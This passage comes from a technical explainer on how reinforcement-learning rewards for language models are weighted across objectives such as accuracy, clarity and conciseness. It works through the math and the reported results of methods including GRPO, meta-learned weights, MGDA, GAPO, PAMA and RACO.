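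Senior physicians compared the two versions of the model on 100 hard questions without knowing which was which. They preferred the three-factor version on 32 questions and the equal-contribution version on 15, and found no clear difference on 53. Severe errors fell from 21 to 9. This is rare expert evidence about answer quality, but the baseline rule had already proved unstable, and the comparison included no model trained with fixed weights.

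An ablation is similarly hard to interpret. Without the difficulty factor, the honesty score declined throughout training, and the researchers conclude that dynamic weights are necessary. But the full rule gave honesty a weight above 6 for the first 100 steps, while the version without the factor kept its weight low. A high fixed weight on honesty might also have prevented the decline.

### Choosing one reward at a time

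An older approach treats the choice of reward as a bandit problem. The program tries several options, records how well each one performs, and increasingly picks the better ones while still occasionally testing the others. Xu and colleagues describe LASER, a 2024 version that picks a single reward model according to features of the input. They object that this discards the scores from all the other reward models.

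In the coat example, if the program picks clarity, the clear but wrong answer C gets an advantage of +1.51, while the correct answers A and B get −0.90 and +0.30. If it picks accuracy on the next visit, both correct answers get +1 and both wrong ones get −1. Over many visits these updates partly balance out, much as a schedule of changing weights acts like its average, but a single update can still strongly reinforce a wrong answer. If a bandit's payoff is based on the rise in whichever reward it picked, it will also tend to pick the reward that is easiest to raise.

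### The same two pass rates under each rule

Suppose accuracy and clarity are both 0-or-1 rewards with equal fixed weights. The table shows accuracy's share of the effective weight (the combined weight on the two rewards after standardization) when each reward has the same pass rate on the prompt as in the whole batch.

| Rule | Accuracy 50%, clarity 95% | Accuracy 5%, clarity 95% | Accuracy 95%, clarity 50% |
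|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO (separate normalization) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GRPO on summed rewards | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| DVAO | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| SAW with GDPO | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| SAW with GRPO | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.09 |

When half the answers are correct and nearly all are clear, every rule except GDPO favours accuracy. Plain GRPO favours it even without dynamic weights, because a reward with a 50% pass rate has the largest spread. SAW with GRPO favours it most, because the spread enters twice, once through the weight and once through the raw reward. Scoring clarity from 0 to 10 instead would cut accuracy's share under SAW with GRPO from 0.91 to 0.50.

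COVER can't have a fixed entry in the table because its weights depend on the targets and on the run so far. They may even move the other way. If the two rewards are uncorrelated, their covariances with GRPO's advantage in the 50% and 95% case are about 0.46 for accuracy and 0.09 for clarity. With a target of 0.10 for both, COVER would raise the weight on clarity, the objective the model has nearly mastered. The difficulty factor in Quark's rule also depends on its targets. With targets of 0.9 for both objectives, $\alpha = 2$ and equal base weights, the rule would give accuracy a weight of 0.69.

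The last column matters most for a service where errors have serious consequences. A model that gives drug dosages may be right 95% of the time and still need to improve, but SAW would give accuracy less than a fifth of the influence. The developer could correct this with priority weights. With GDPO, accuracy would need 4.4 times the priority of clarity just to have equal influence, and about 10 times once the model was right 99% of the time.

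## Weights learned from gradients or from an outer goal

Meta-learning tests whether a new set of weights makes the model better at what its developers want, which none of the rules based on training statistics do. An inner loop trains the model on the weighted sum of rewards, and an outer loop adjusts the weights to improve a goal the developers choose, such as accuracy on held-out questions.

### The outer gradient

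Let $g_i$ be the gradient of objective $i$, the direction in parameter space that raises its average reward fastest. One step of the inner loop with learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameters from $\theta$ to

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta \sum_i w_i\, g_i$$

If $F$ is the outer goal, the chain rule gives the effect of slightly raising one weight:

$$\frac{\partial F(\theta')}{\partial w_i} = \eta\,\langle \nabla F(\theta'),\, g_i\rangle \approx \eta\,\langle \nabla F(\theta),\, g_i\rangle$$

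The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies two gradients parameter by parameter and adds the results. The inner product is positive if training on objective $i$ also improves the outer goal. When the goal is held-out accuracy, for example, the inner product for clarity is positive only if learning to write clearly also makes more answers correct.

The approximation is linear in the weights, so maximizing it would put all the weight on the objective with the largest inner product. To avoid such jumps, the outer loop pays a penalty of strength $\mu$ for the KL divergence between the new weights and the old ones. The covariance law began with the same kind of trade-off, and the solution is again an exponential tilt, this time of the weights:

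$$w_i^{new} = \frac{w_i\, e^{\eta I_i/\mu}}{\sum_k w_k\, e^{\eta I_k/\mu}}, \qquad I_i = \langle \nabla F(\theta),\, g_i\rangle$$

### The plain sum as the goal

The gradient rule that Lu and colleagues propose uses this update, with the unweighted sum of all the objectives as the outer goal. The influence of objective $i$ is then

$$I_i = \Big\langle g_i,\ \sum_k g_k\Big\rangle = \|g_i\|^2 + \sum_{k\neq i}\langle g_i,\, g_k\rangle$$

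A long gradient is taken as a sign that the model still has much to learn about an objective. The remaining terms measure how much training on that objective helps with the others.

Lu and colleagues intend the rule for cases where users haven't stated their preferences, but the plain sum still implies a preference, because it values one more correct answer in a hundred exactly as much as one more clear or short answer. A developer who values accuracy twice as much as clarity could use $2J_{acc} + J_{cla}$ as the goal, where $J$ is an average reward, and leave the rest of the procedure unchanged. The rewards must also be on comparable scales. Lu and colleagues' rewards are all 0 or 1, but grading clarity from 0 to 10 would make its gradient ten times as long and the squared term 100 times as large.

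Suppose the gradient is (2, 0) for accuracy and (−0.6, 0.8) for clarity. Their sum is (1.4, 0.8), so the influence is 2.8 for accuracy and −0.84 + 0.64 = −0.2 for clarity. Lu and colleagues chose a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and a $\mu$ of $10^{-5}$, which gives a starting rate $\eta/\mu$ of 0.1. If the weights start equal, the update multiplies accuracy's weight by $e^{0.28} = 1.32$ and clarity's by $e^{-0.02} = 0.98$. After rescaling, the weights are 0.57 for accuracy and 0.43 for clarity.

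The table shows how fast each objective changes, per unit of learning rate, when the model takes a small step with various weights.

| Weight on accuracy | Accuracy | Clarity | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | +0.36 | +0.34 | +0.70 |
| 0.50 | +1.40 | −0.10 | +1.30 |
| 0.57 | +1.79 | −0.26 | +1.52 |
| 1.00 | +4.00 | −1.20 | +2.80 |

Equal weights already lower clarity, and the new weights lower it more than twice as fast. Any weight on accuracy between 0.23 and 0.45 would improve both objectives, and some Pareto-style methods use minimum-norm updates to find a weight in that range. The gradient rule moves the weight away from that range because accuracy gains more than clarity loses. If the gradients stayed the same, accuracy would have 95% of the weight after ten updates.

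Lu and colleagues prove that the ratio between two weights stays bounded if the rates $\eta/\mu$ add up to a finite total $\ell$. Starting from equal weights, the bound is $e^{2KC^2\ell}$, where $K$ is the number of objectives and $C$ is the maximum gradient length. With three objectives, gradients no longer than 1, and a rate that falls linearly from 0.1 to zero over 300 steps, the bound is about $10^{39}$, so one objective could still take nearly all the weight in practice.

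### What the rule can and can't correct

In the full version of the problem, the outer loop searches for the weights that give the highest unweighted sum of rewards after a model is trained to completion on the weighted sum. Equal weights always solve this problem, because training to completion on them maximizes the unweighted sum directly. Learned weights can therefore help only when training is imperfect, by changing how training proceeds, for instance by speeding up learning or avoiding a stall.

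Lu and colleagues make the problem manageable by looking only one step ahead, so their rule can miss delayed harm. In Lu and Jiang's runs on MATH-500, joint training reduced accuracy only slightly at first, and most of the drop came later. A rule based on each step's immediate effect is unlikely to reduce the weight on conciseness before then.

The rule can also lower the weight of an objective that is already subject to interference. Under the idealized update behind the covariance law, an objective's influence is the covariance between its reward and the plain sum. In the earlier example with one long, correct answer and three short, wrong ones, this covariance is negative only for accuracy. The gradient rule would therefore lower the weight on accuracy, even though equal weights were already making accuracy worse. COVER, which raises a weight when covariance is low, would do the opposite.

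A longer gradient doesn't always mean more room to improve, because the gradient of a 0-or-1 reward is also short when the model almost never earns it. The earlier model is correct 2% of the time and clear 50% of the time. If each objective depends on its own parameter, the log-odds of success, then each gradient equals the variance of its reward, and clarity's influence is more than 160 times accuracy's. The rule would move weight to clarity, although accuracy has far more room to improve.

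Noise in the gradient estimates also distorts the weights. The program estimates every gradient from one batch of answers, and the squared length of a noisy estimate is on average larger than the true squared length. A grader that awards points at random has a true gradient of zero but a positive estimated influence, so its weight can rise. Calculating the two sides of each inner product from separate halves of the batch would remove this bias but make the estimates noisier.

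### Learned weights on MATH-500

Lu and colleagues tested the rule on Qwen3-8B with MATH-500, using their rule-checked rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. The learned weights started equal. The derivation assumes that the gradient of the total is the weighted sum of the separate gradients, so the researchers left the KL penalty out of the rewards and effectively turned off clipping. The assumption still holds only approximately for GRPO, which divides each rollout group's scores by a standard deviation that depends on the weights. To save computation, the researchers calculated the gradients from layers 10 to 25 only.

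They also tested two other training methods: REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient, and RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others in its group. Each entry in the table gives accuracy, length in tokens and clarity, averaged over the checkpoints on a run's Pareto front.

| Weights | GRPO | REINFORCE | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-focused | 0.836 / 831 / 0.948 | 0.764 / 1,375 / 0.830 | 0.815 / 1,100 / 0.905 |
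| Balanced | 0.830 / 861 / 0.960 | 0.760 / 1,336 / 0.850 | 0.820 / 847 / 0.937 |
| Efficiency-focused | 0.835 / 842 / 0.950 | 0.755 / 1,361 / 0.825 | 0.830 / 824 / 0.940 |
| Learned | 0.836 / 650 / 0.980 | 0.802 / 1,202 / 0.868 | 0.820 / 701 / 0.980 |

Under GRPO, the learned weights matched the accuracy of the best fixed setting, and the answers were 181 tokens shorter and slightly clearer by the rule-based measure. With REINFORCE, the learned weights produced the most accurate, shortest and clearest answers. With RLOO, their answers were the shortest and clearest but not the most accurate.

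The fixed-weight runs did better under the training settings that Lu and colleagues used for their other method, with ordinary clipping and a constant learning rate. With these settings under GRPO, the efficiency-focused weights reached 0.837 accuracy, 650 tokens and 0.970, practically the same as the learned weights. Under RLOO, the same fixed weights reached 0.830, 565 tokens and 0.967, which is more accurate and shorter than the learned result. Under REINFORCE, the fixed-weight runs scored between 0.778 and 0.798 on accuracy with at most 872 tokens, compared with 0.802 and 1,202 tokens for the learned weights. Most of the advantage of learned weights disappears when they are compared with the best fixed-weight run under any settings, which is the relevant comparison for a developer deciding whether to use them.

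It is also unclear how the weights produced the shorter answers. The learned weight on conciseness settled near 0.2, lower than in any fixed setting, yet the GRPO run with learned weights gave shorter answers than any fixed-weight GRPO run in the table. Among the fixed settings, raising the weight on conciseness from 0.25 to 0.375 didn't shorten the answers. A run with weights fixed at the rule's final values would help show whether the weights mattered.

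The accuracy differences under GRPO are too small to interpret. The test set is only part of MATH-500, and even with all 500 problems the standard error of an accuracy of 0.83 would be 1.7 percentage points. Lu and colleagues also acknowledge that a better average over a front doesn't guarantee a better front. For example, if a run finds a new checkpoint with very short answers and slightly lower accuracy, its front grows but its average accuracy falls.

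Learned weights reached the Pareto front in 6.1 fewer steps on average, a reduction of about 9%. But the runs took an average of 24 hours on eight Nvidia H200 processors, compared with 14 hours for the hypervolume method on the same hardware.

### Other models and tasks

The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on algebra problems from the larger MATH dataset and on SafeSQL, where the model writes code that must retrieve the right data and resist injection attacks. On MATH-500, they added DeepSeek-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. They report better trade-offs than with fixed weights, and the gradient rule did best overall. On Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, the plotted front for accuracy and clarity shrank to a single point because nearly every answer passed the clarity rule. Those runs therefore provide almost no evidence about clarity, though they do provide some about accuracy and length.

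Gains were limited on Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the two models that lost accuracy whenever their answers got shorter. We would expect this if the objectives conflict. The outer loop can shift weight between accuracy and length, but in a plain sum, a gain on one fully offsets an equal loss on the other. Lu and colleagues suggest that future methods should help decide which objective to prioritize in such cases.

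They also compared their methods with PAMA, a minimum-norm method. Its code wasn't public, so they wrote their own version, which reached an accuracy of only 0.34 to 0.38. Its answers averaged more than 1,900 tokens, close to the limit of 2,048. Many answers probably hit the limit before they reached a result, so this is a weak test of PAMA.

### The hypervolume method

When users have stated their preferences, Lu and colleagues keep the weights fixed and scale the whole reward. After each training step, the program tests the new model on validation questions and calculates $\Delta HV$, the hypervolume that this checkpoint adds to the front of earlier ones. In the next step it multiplies every answer's total by

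$$c = 0.5 + 1.5\tanh(\Delta HV)$$

A checkpoint that adds nothing gives a factor of 0.5, and one that adds 0.1 gives 0.65. The factor applies to answers sampled after the improvement, so it doesn't single out the behaviour that extended the front. At most it makes the next update larger or smaller.

With GRPO, even this effect should disappear. Multiplying every total by $c$ multiplies the group's mean and standard deviation by $c$ as well:

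$$A_i = \frac{c\,s_i - c\,\text{mean}(s)}{c\,\text{std}(s)} = \frac{s_i - \text{mean}(s)}{\text{std}(s)}$$

In the coat example with equal weights, multiplying by 1.5 raises the totals from 0.6, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 to 0.9, 1.2, 0.75 and 0.15, but the advantages stay at +0.39, +1.18, 0.00 and −1.57.

Whether this happened in practice depends on the software. Lu and colleagues used a training library called verl. According to its documentation page *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, verl divides by the standard deviation unless developers switch the division off, and Lu and colleagues don't mention that switch in the settings they list. If they kept the default, the factor had essentially no effect on the reward part of their GRPO updates. It could still have a small effect if the program subtracted a KL penalty from the scaled reward before normalizing. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*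 describes another common variant, which takes the standard deviation over the whole batch. This wouldn't restore the factor either, because every answer in a step has the same factor, so it still cancels.

Lu and colleagues found that a reward of zero led to longer and less accurate answers, so they set the minimum factor at 0.5. This fits the account above, because zero is the only factor that doesn't cancel. It makes every total equal, so the advantages become zero and only other terms, such as the one that encourages varied output, still affect the model.

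The table compares the method with the same fixed weights without the factor. The entries again give accuracy, tokens and clarity.

| Method and weights | Without the factor | With the factor |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, accuracy-focused | 0.832 / 701 / 0.962 | 0.850 / 619 / 0.970 |
| GRPO, balanced | 0.832 / 687 / 0.935 | 0.825 / 683 / 0.955 |
| GRPO, efficiency-focused | 0.837 / 650 / 0.970 | 0.840 / 731 / 0.967 |
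| REINFORCE, accuracy-focused | 0.789 / 837 / 0.977 | 0.805 / 827 / 0.988 |
| REINFORCE, balanced | 0.798 / 872 / 0.994 | 0.788 / 837 / 0.978 |
| REINFORCE, efficiency-focused | 0.778 / 676 / 0.985 | 0.790 / 618 / 1.000 |
| RLOO, accuracy-focused | 0.827 / 677 / 0.965 | 0.829 / 813 / 0.940 |
| RLOO, balanced | 0.820 / 720 / 0.940 | 0.823 / 639 / 0.955 |
| RLOO, efficiency-focused | 0.830 / 565 / 0.967 | 0.843 / 700 / 0.980 |

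Runs with the factor did better on all three measures in four of the nine comparisons. If the factor cancelled under GRPO, the differences in the first three rows are due to chance, and they reach 0.018 in accuracy and 82 tokens in length. Most of the differences in the other six rows are no larger.

REINFORCE and RLOO in their basic forms don't divide by the standard deviation, so the factor acts like a temporary change in their learning rate. Lu and colleagues found that the balanced REINFORCE run had higher factors than the other two and did worse, and they suggest that overly large updates interfered with training. Because identical settings produced very different learning speeds under REINFORCE, they ran each version three times and reported the run that converged fastest. With the factor, training reached the front 2.5 steps sooner under GRPO, but 1.7 steps later under REINFORCE and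 1.4 steps later under RLOO.

### Goals that the training rewards don't contain

An outer loop is more useful when its goal differs from every weighted sum of the training rewards, because then no set of weights, equal or otherwise, is right by default. If the objective is clear explanations, a good outer goal would be the share of readers who can answer questions about an explanation, while the inner loop trains on a fast grader or a rule.

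Readers are too slow to supply a gradient at every step, but the outer loop can instead try several changes to the weights and keep those that improve the readers' results. This is a bandit problem, like LASER's choice of a single reward model, but the options are changes to the weights. Min, Perez-Rosas and colleagues introduced two methods of this general kind, DynaOpt and C-DynaOpt, in *Dynamic Reward Adjustment in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Counselor Reflection Generation*. They trained models to write a counsellor's reflections on what a client has said, with rewards for fluency, coherence and the quality of the reflection. All the rewards stay in the total while the bandit adjusts their weights, so a single update is less likely to reinforce a fluent but poor reflection than if the bandit had chosen fluency as the only reward.

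Measuring the outer goal precisely enough requires many answers. Suppose about 80% of readers answer correctly and a change in the weights raises this by two percentage points. For the difference to be twice its standard error, each of the two measurements needs about 3,200 independent answers. With 100 answers per measurement, the standard error of the difference is almost six points, and the bandit's updates would mostly reflect noise.

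### Weighting the training examples

The same derivation works if the outer loop adjusts the weights on training examples. Let $x_n$ be the weight on example $n$, $\ell_n$ the training loss on that example and $f$ the loss on a validation set. A training step now subtracts $\eta\sum_n x_n \nabla \ell_n$ from the parameters, so

$$\frac{\partial f(\theta')}{\partial x_n} \approx -\eta\,\langle \nabla f,\, \nabla \ell_n\rangle$$

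An example gains weight if learning from it reduces the validation loss. Example weights can therefore correct faults that reward weights can't. If an annotator preferred a fluent but wrong answer, the outer loop can reduce the weight on that comparison without changing the weight on accuracy. The correction is only as good as the validation labels, which need to come from people who notice such errors.

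When there are several validation losses, a training example can improve one and worsen another, so the outer loop needs a way to trade them off. *A Tale of Two Problems* (Zhang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. In its example from language-model training, the inner problem weights the training data, and the outer problem has validation losses for qualities such as helpfulness and toxicity. The method combines the outer losses with a form of Tchebycheff scoring, which multiplies each loss by a preference weight and reduces the largest result. People still have to choose the preference weights, but these now apply to the outcomes they care about and no longer control the size of each training update.

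Zhang and colleagues also look beyond a single training step. The exact outer gradient depends on how the fully trained model would shift if the weights changed, and the usual formula requires inverting a matrix of second derivatives with one row per parameter. Most theory ensures that this matrix can be inverted by assuming the inner loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction and has one lowest point. Zhang and colleagues need only ordinary convexity, which allows flat directions and many equally good solutions. They replace the inner training problem with the condition that its gradient is zero and penalize violations of that condition.

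They prove that the method approaches a stationary solution with an error proportional to $S/\sqrt{T}$, where $S$ is the number of outer losses and $T$ the number of steps. Halving the error, or keeping it constant with twice as many losses, therefore takes four times as many steps. They tested the method on data weighting for reward models and for language-model alignment, and report that it worked efficiently in both. The guarantee doesn't cover large neural networks, whose training loss isn't convex. The gradient of such a loss can also be zero at a saddle point, where the loss still falls in some directions.

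### Weights fitted to people's choices

Developers can also estimate the weights before training, from comparisons in which people choose the better answer overall. Putting the weighted sum into the Bradley–Terry model gives

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i w_i\,(r_i(y_1) - r_i(y_2))}}$$

Fitting the weights to people's choices between two answers is logistic regression, with the differences in rewards as inputs and the weights as coefficients. Suppose people choose the correct answer 88% of the time when two answers are equally clear, and the clear answer 73% of the time when they are equally correct. The log-odds are 2 and 1, so accuracy gets two thirds of the weight. When a correct but unclear answer is paired with a clear but wrong one, the model predicts that people choose the correct one 73% of the time. If the real figure is far from that, no single pair of weights describes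 these people's preferences.

This method addresses which trade-off people want, but it doesn't guarantee that training will reach that trade-off. The weights stay fixed once training begins. They apply to the raw rewards, so a developer who uses GDPO has to multiply each weight by the typical spread of its reward.

Fitted weights reflect people's mistakes as well as their values. Suppose the same people miss half of the wrong answers and choose at random in those cases. They then pick the correct answer only 69% of the time, and the fitted coefficient for accuracy drops from 2 to 0.8. Accuracy's share of the weight falls from 67% to 44%, although these people care about it as much as before. An accurate grader can't fix this, because the error is in the choices, not the rewards. Developers could reduce the error by telling people which answers are correct before they choose.

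### A separate set of weights for each prompt

A drug-dosage question and a request for a bedtime story call for different balances between accuracy and clarity. ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024, handles this with a small gating network that reads the prompt $x$ and produces weights that add up to one:

$$s(x,y) = \sum_i w_i(x)\, r_i(x,y)$$

Developers first train the model to score separate qualities, then fit the gating network to human comparisons with a Bradley–Terry loss like the one above. LASER also chooses based on the prompt, but doesn't blend the rewards.

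A gating network that takes only the prompt as input gives every answer in a rollout group the same weights, so the score on any one prompt is still an ordinary weighted sum. In the earlier example with a correct but unreadable answer, a readable but wrong one and a middling answer C, no such network can rank C first.

Errors in people's choices can do more damage here than with a single set of weights, because the network can learn differently distorted weights for each subject. If people fail to notice 90% of the wrong answers to medical questions, the fitted coefficient for accuracy on those questions is about 0.15, compared with 1 for clarity. Accuracy then has 13% of the weight on the questions where readers are least able to protect themselves from errors. A developer can set a minimum weight on accuracy for such subjects, or have experts make the comparisons.

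Average scores can also make useful per-prompt weights look bad. Suppose a model has two possible answers to each of two questions, with these rewards for accuracy and clarity:

| Question | Precise answer | Plain answer |
|---|---|---|
| Drug dosage | 1.0 / 0.5 | 0.9 / 0.9 |
| Homework | 1.0 / 0.7 | 0.6 / 0.9 |

With an accuracy weight of 0.9 for the dosage question and 0.3 for the homework question, the precise dosage answer and the plain homework answer score highest, averaging 0.80 for accuracy and 0.70 for clarity. With a fixed weight of 0.5, the other two answers score highest, averaging 0.95 for accuracy and 0.80 for clarity. Both averages are higher, but the patient gets a less accurate dosage. To judge per-prompt weights fairly, developers have to report accuracy and clarity separately for each kind of question.

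## Pareto-style methods

Every method described so far trains with weights set by people or by a rule. Pareto-style methods either avoid choosing weights, by looking for updates that worsen no objective, or postpone the choice, by preparing for many trade-offs.

### The minimum-norm update

The Multiple-Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA), which Jean-Antoine Désidéri published in 2012, mixes the objectives' gradients in the proportion that makes the result as short as possible. With one gradient for accuracy and one for clarity, the update is

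$$d = \alpha\, g_{acc} + (1-\alpha)\, g_{cla}$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, $d$ moves along the straight line between the tips of the two gradients, and MGDA picks the point on this line closest to the origin. At that point the derivative of $\|d\|^2$ with respect to $\alpha$ is zero, so

$$\langle d,\ g_{acc} - g_{cla}\rangle = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \alpha = \frac{\langle g_{cla},\ g_{cla} - g_{acc}\rangle}{\|g_{acc} - g_{cla}\|^2}$$

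If the formula gives a value below 0, MGDA uses 0, and if it gives a value above 1, MGDA uses 1. Otherwise, $d$ has the same inner product with both gradients. This inner product is an objective's gain per unit of learning rate from a small step along $d$, so both objectives gain equally. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with any number of objectives, all those with nonzero weight gain equally.

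In the earlier example, the gradient was (2, 0) for accuracy and (−0.6, 0.8) for clarity. The formula gives accuracy a weight of $\alpha = 2.2/7.4$, or about 0.30, and the resulting update is (0.17, 0.56). Accuracy and clarity each gain 0.35. Equal weights instead lower clarity, and Lu and colleagues' gradient rule raises accuracy's weight from 0.50 to 0.57.

MGDA's guarantee holds only for a small step and for the true gradients. In practice, training estimates the gradients from one batch of answers, so an update that helps both objectives on that batch can still harm one on other prompts.

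### Where MGDA stops

MGDA stops at a Pareto-stationary point, where some weighted average of the gradients is zero. With two objectives, either the gradients point in exactly opposite directions or one of them is zero. No small change then improves both objectives to first order.

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) can stop at any Pareto-stationary point, so the balance it reaches between objectives depends on the starting model. Suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$, its accuracy score is $-(\theta-1)^2$ and its clarity score is $-(\theta+1)^2$. Every value of $\theta$ from −1 to 1 is Pareto-stationary. If training starts at 3, MGDA moves down to 1 and stops at the best possible accuracy. From −3 it moves up to −1 and stops at the best possible clarity, and from 0.2 it never moves. Fixed weights of $w$ on accuracy and $1-w$ on clarity lead to $\theta = 2w - 1$ from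 any starting point.

A model can also be stationary while performing poorly on every objective. If none of the answers in a batch is correct, the estimated accuracy gradient is zero. MGDA then puts all the weight on accuracy and makes no update, even if clarity could still improve a lot.

MGDA also gives most of the weight to the objective with the shorter gradient in less extreme cases. For the earlier model that is correct 2% of the time and clear 50% of the time, with a separate parameter for each objective, MGDA gives accuracy 99.4% of the weight. Compared with equal weights, accuracy improves twice as fast, but clarity improves about 80 times more slowly.

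The same mechanism harms accuracy when clarity has the shorter gradient. If the model has nearly mastered clarity and its clarity gradient shrinks to a tenth of its earlier length, (−0.06, 0.08), accuracy's gain falls from 0.35 to 0.006. Accuracy's own gradient hasn't changed, but MGDA limits accuracy's gain to match clarity's.

### GAPO: rescaling the gradients first

Li and colleagues designed GAPO to fix this. It divides each gradient by its length raised to a power $p$, where $p$ is 1 or 2, and then solves the minimum-norm problem. They prove that each objective's gain is then proportional to its original gradient length raised to the same power. An objective with a longer gradient can therefore improve faster than one with a shorter gradient, while both still improve.

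With $p = 1$, every rescaled gradient has length 1, and the shortest mixture of two such gradients always gives them equal weight. In the example, the update is (0.2, 0.4), and accuracy gains 0.40 while clarity gains 0.20. If clarity's gradient shrinks to a tenth of its length, accuracy still gains 0.40. The drawback, as with separate reward normalization, is that noise from an objective the model has already mastered counts as much as a real signal.

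Calculating full gradients for every objective takes a lot of memory, so Li and colleagues used only the gradients of the model's last layer. The guarantee that every objective improves doesn't extend to the rest of the network.

The table shows average scores for Mistral-7B models trained for helpfulness and harmlessness. The test prompts come from PKU-SafeRLHF, and the scores come from the same two reward models used in training. Fast RL uses dynamic weights, and Safe RLHF is the multiplier method of Dai and colleagues.

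| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| Helpfulness reward only | 9.52 | −11.77 |
| Harmlessness reward only | −7.21 | 13.05 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 |
| Fast RL | 6.93 | 6.08 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 |
| GAPO, $p = 1$ | 7.48 | 7.92 |
| GAPO, $p = 2$ | 7.67 | 6.81 |

Both versions of GAPO beat MGDA on both objectives. Li and colleagues suspect that Safe RLHF barely improved harmlessness because the starting model already nearly met the limit, so the multiplier fell quickly. The learned graders scored the two versions of GAPO similarly, but GPT-4o, which judged answers to 129 ordinary and 83 provocative prompts, rated $p = 1$ well above $p = 2$.

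The table has no row for fixed weights, which matters more than usual because the paper gives two versions of GAPO's update. The main text applies GAPO's weights to the rescaled gradients, but the appendix applies them to the original losses. With two objectives and $p = 1$, those weights are always one half each, so the appendix version is an ordinary sum with equal fixed weights. If the experiments used that version, the best result in the table is not evidence about the effect of rescaling.

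A variant called P-GAPO incorporates user preferences by multiplying each unit-length gradient by the user's weight for that objective and adding the results, without solving a minimum-norm problem. It therefore doesn't guarantee that both objectives improve. In the example, clarity falls if accuracy has more than 62.5% of the weight, and accuracy falls if its weight is below 37.5%.

Li and colleagues compared P-GAPO with fixed reward weights, using helpfulness weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. P-GAPO mostly did better at 0.4 and 0.6, and fixed weights did slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. The same weight isn't equivalent in the two methods, because fixed weighting applies it to raw rewards and P-GAPO applies it to gradients of equal length. It is therefore fairer to compare the whole Pareto fronts, where P-GAPO has an advantage only in the middle.

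### PAMA: comparing advantages instead of gradients

The minimum-norm rule is computationally demanding mainly because it requires producing and storing a separate gradient for each objective. In *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, He and Maghsudi (2025) aim to reduce the computation the rule requires. They calculate that comparing the gradients of ten objectives in a model with 10 billion parameters takes about $10^{12}$ operations, and call such methods infeasible at this scale. But a model of that size needs roughly as many operations to read 50 tokens.

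PAMA works with advantages, which are single numbers. It sets negative advantages to zero and finds the weighted average of the resulting numbers that is closest to zero. Since none of them is negative, this is the smallest one. PAMA therefore reinforces an answer according to the objective on which it did worst, and ignores any answer that is at or below average on even one objective.

We can apply this to the coat example, using the standardized rewards as advantages.

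| Answer | Accuracy advantage | Clarity advantage | PAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, dense | +1.00 | −0.90 | 0 |
| B: correct, fairly clear | +1.00 | +0.30 | 0.30 |
| C: wrong, very clear | −1.00 | +1.51 | 0 |
| D: wrong, muddled | −1.00 | −0.90 | 0 |

Training reinforces only B, the answer most readers would want. The wrong answers become rarer only as B becomes more common.

If the model never samples B, PAMA makes no update. For example, when the model gives A, C and D equally often, each answer is below average on at least one objective. Yet replacing D with equal shares of A and C would raise average accuracy from 0.33 to 0.50 and average clarity from 0.47 to 0.60. He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto-stationary point, but their proof treats the policy as a single probability. In this three-answer example, PAMA stops at a point that isn't Pareto-stationary.

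The experiments rewarded long answers alongside another quality. With GPT-2 and eight random seeds, PAMA scored 2.32 for positive sentiment and 1.42 for length, compared with 1.62 and 1.23 for a fixed weighted sum. With LLaMA-2 7B and a single seed, PAMA had the best harmlessness score (0.44, against −0.13 for fixed weights) but the lowest length score (3.14, against 5.35). He and Maghsudi describe this result as optimizing both objectives, but the two methods reached different trade-offs.

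They also report beating MGDA, but their MGDA baseline also uses advantages instead of gradients, and it keeps negative advantages. When an answer's advantages have different signs, the mixture closest to zero is zero, so the baseline learns nothing from that answer. Its poor results are therefore weak evidence of how MGDA performs with real gradients. Lu and Jiang compare nine algorithms, including MGDA and PAMA.

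PAMA adds only one small value-estimating layer per objective. He and Maghsudi fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on a single 48-gigabyte graphics card, with the help of 8-bit quantization and training only a small set of added parameters.

### RACO: resolving conflicts around the user's weights

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RACO, a method that keeps the user's weights and corrects the update only where gradients conflict. RACO computes one DPO loss per objective, so it needs no reward model.

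It builds on conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), a multi-task learning method from 2021. If $g_0$ is the weighted sum of the gradients, CAGrad searches within a limited distance of $g_0$ for the update that gives the least-favoured objective the largest gain:

$$\max_d\ \min_i\ \langle g_i, d\rangle \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|d - g_0\| \le c\,\|g_0\|$$

When $c = 0$, the solution is the plain weighted sum $g_0$. Otherwise, it is $g_0$ plus a correction of length $c\,\|g_0\|$ that points along another mixture of the gradients, with coefficients $p_i$. RACO caps each $p_i$ at the user's weight $w_i$, because Chen and colleagues found that the correction can otherwise point too far towards an objective the user cares little about.

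The next table shows the results of applying several rules to the same two gradients. The gains are per unit of learning rate, so their balance within a row matters more than their size.

| Rule | Update | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, 0.5 / 0.5 | (0.70, 0.40) | +1.40 | −0.10 |
| Fixed weights, 0.8 / 0.2 | (1.48, 0.16) | +2.96 | −0.76 |
| MGDA | (0.17, 0.56) | +0.35 | +0.35 |
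| GAPO, $p = 1$ | (0.20, 0.40) | +0.40 | +0.20 |
| RACO, 0.5 / 0.5, $c = 0.4$ | (0.51, 0.66) | +1.01 | +0.22 |
| RACO, 0.8 / 0.2, $c = 0.4$ | (1.12, 0.64) | +2.25 | −0.16 |

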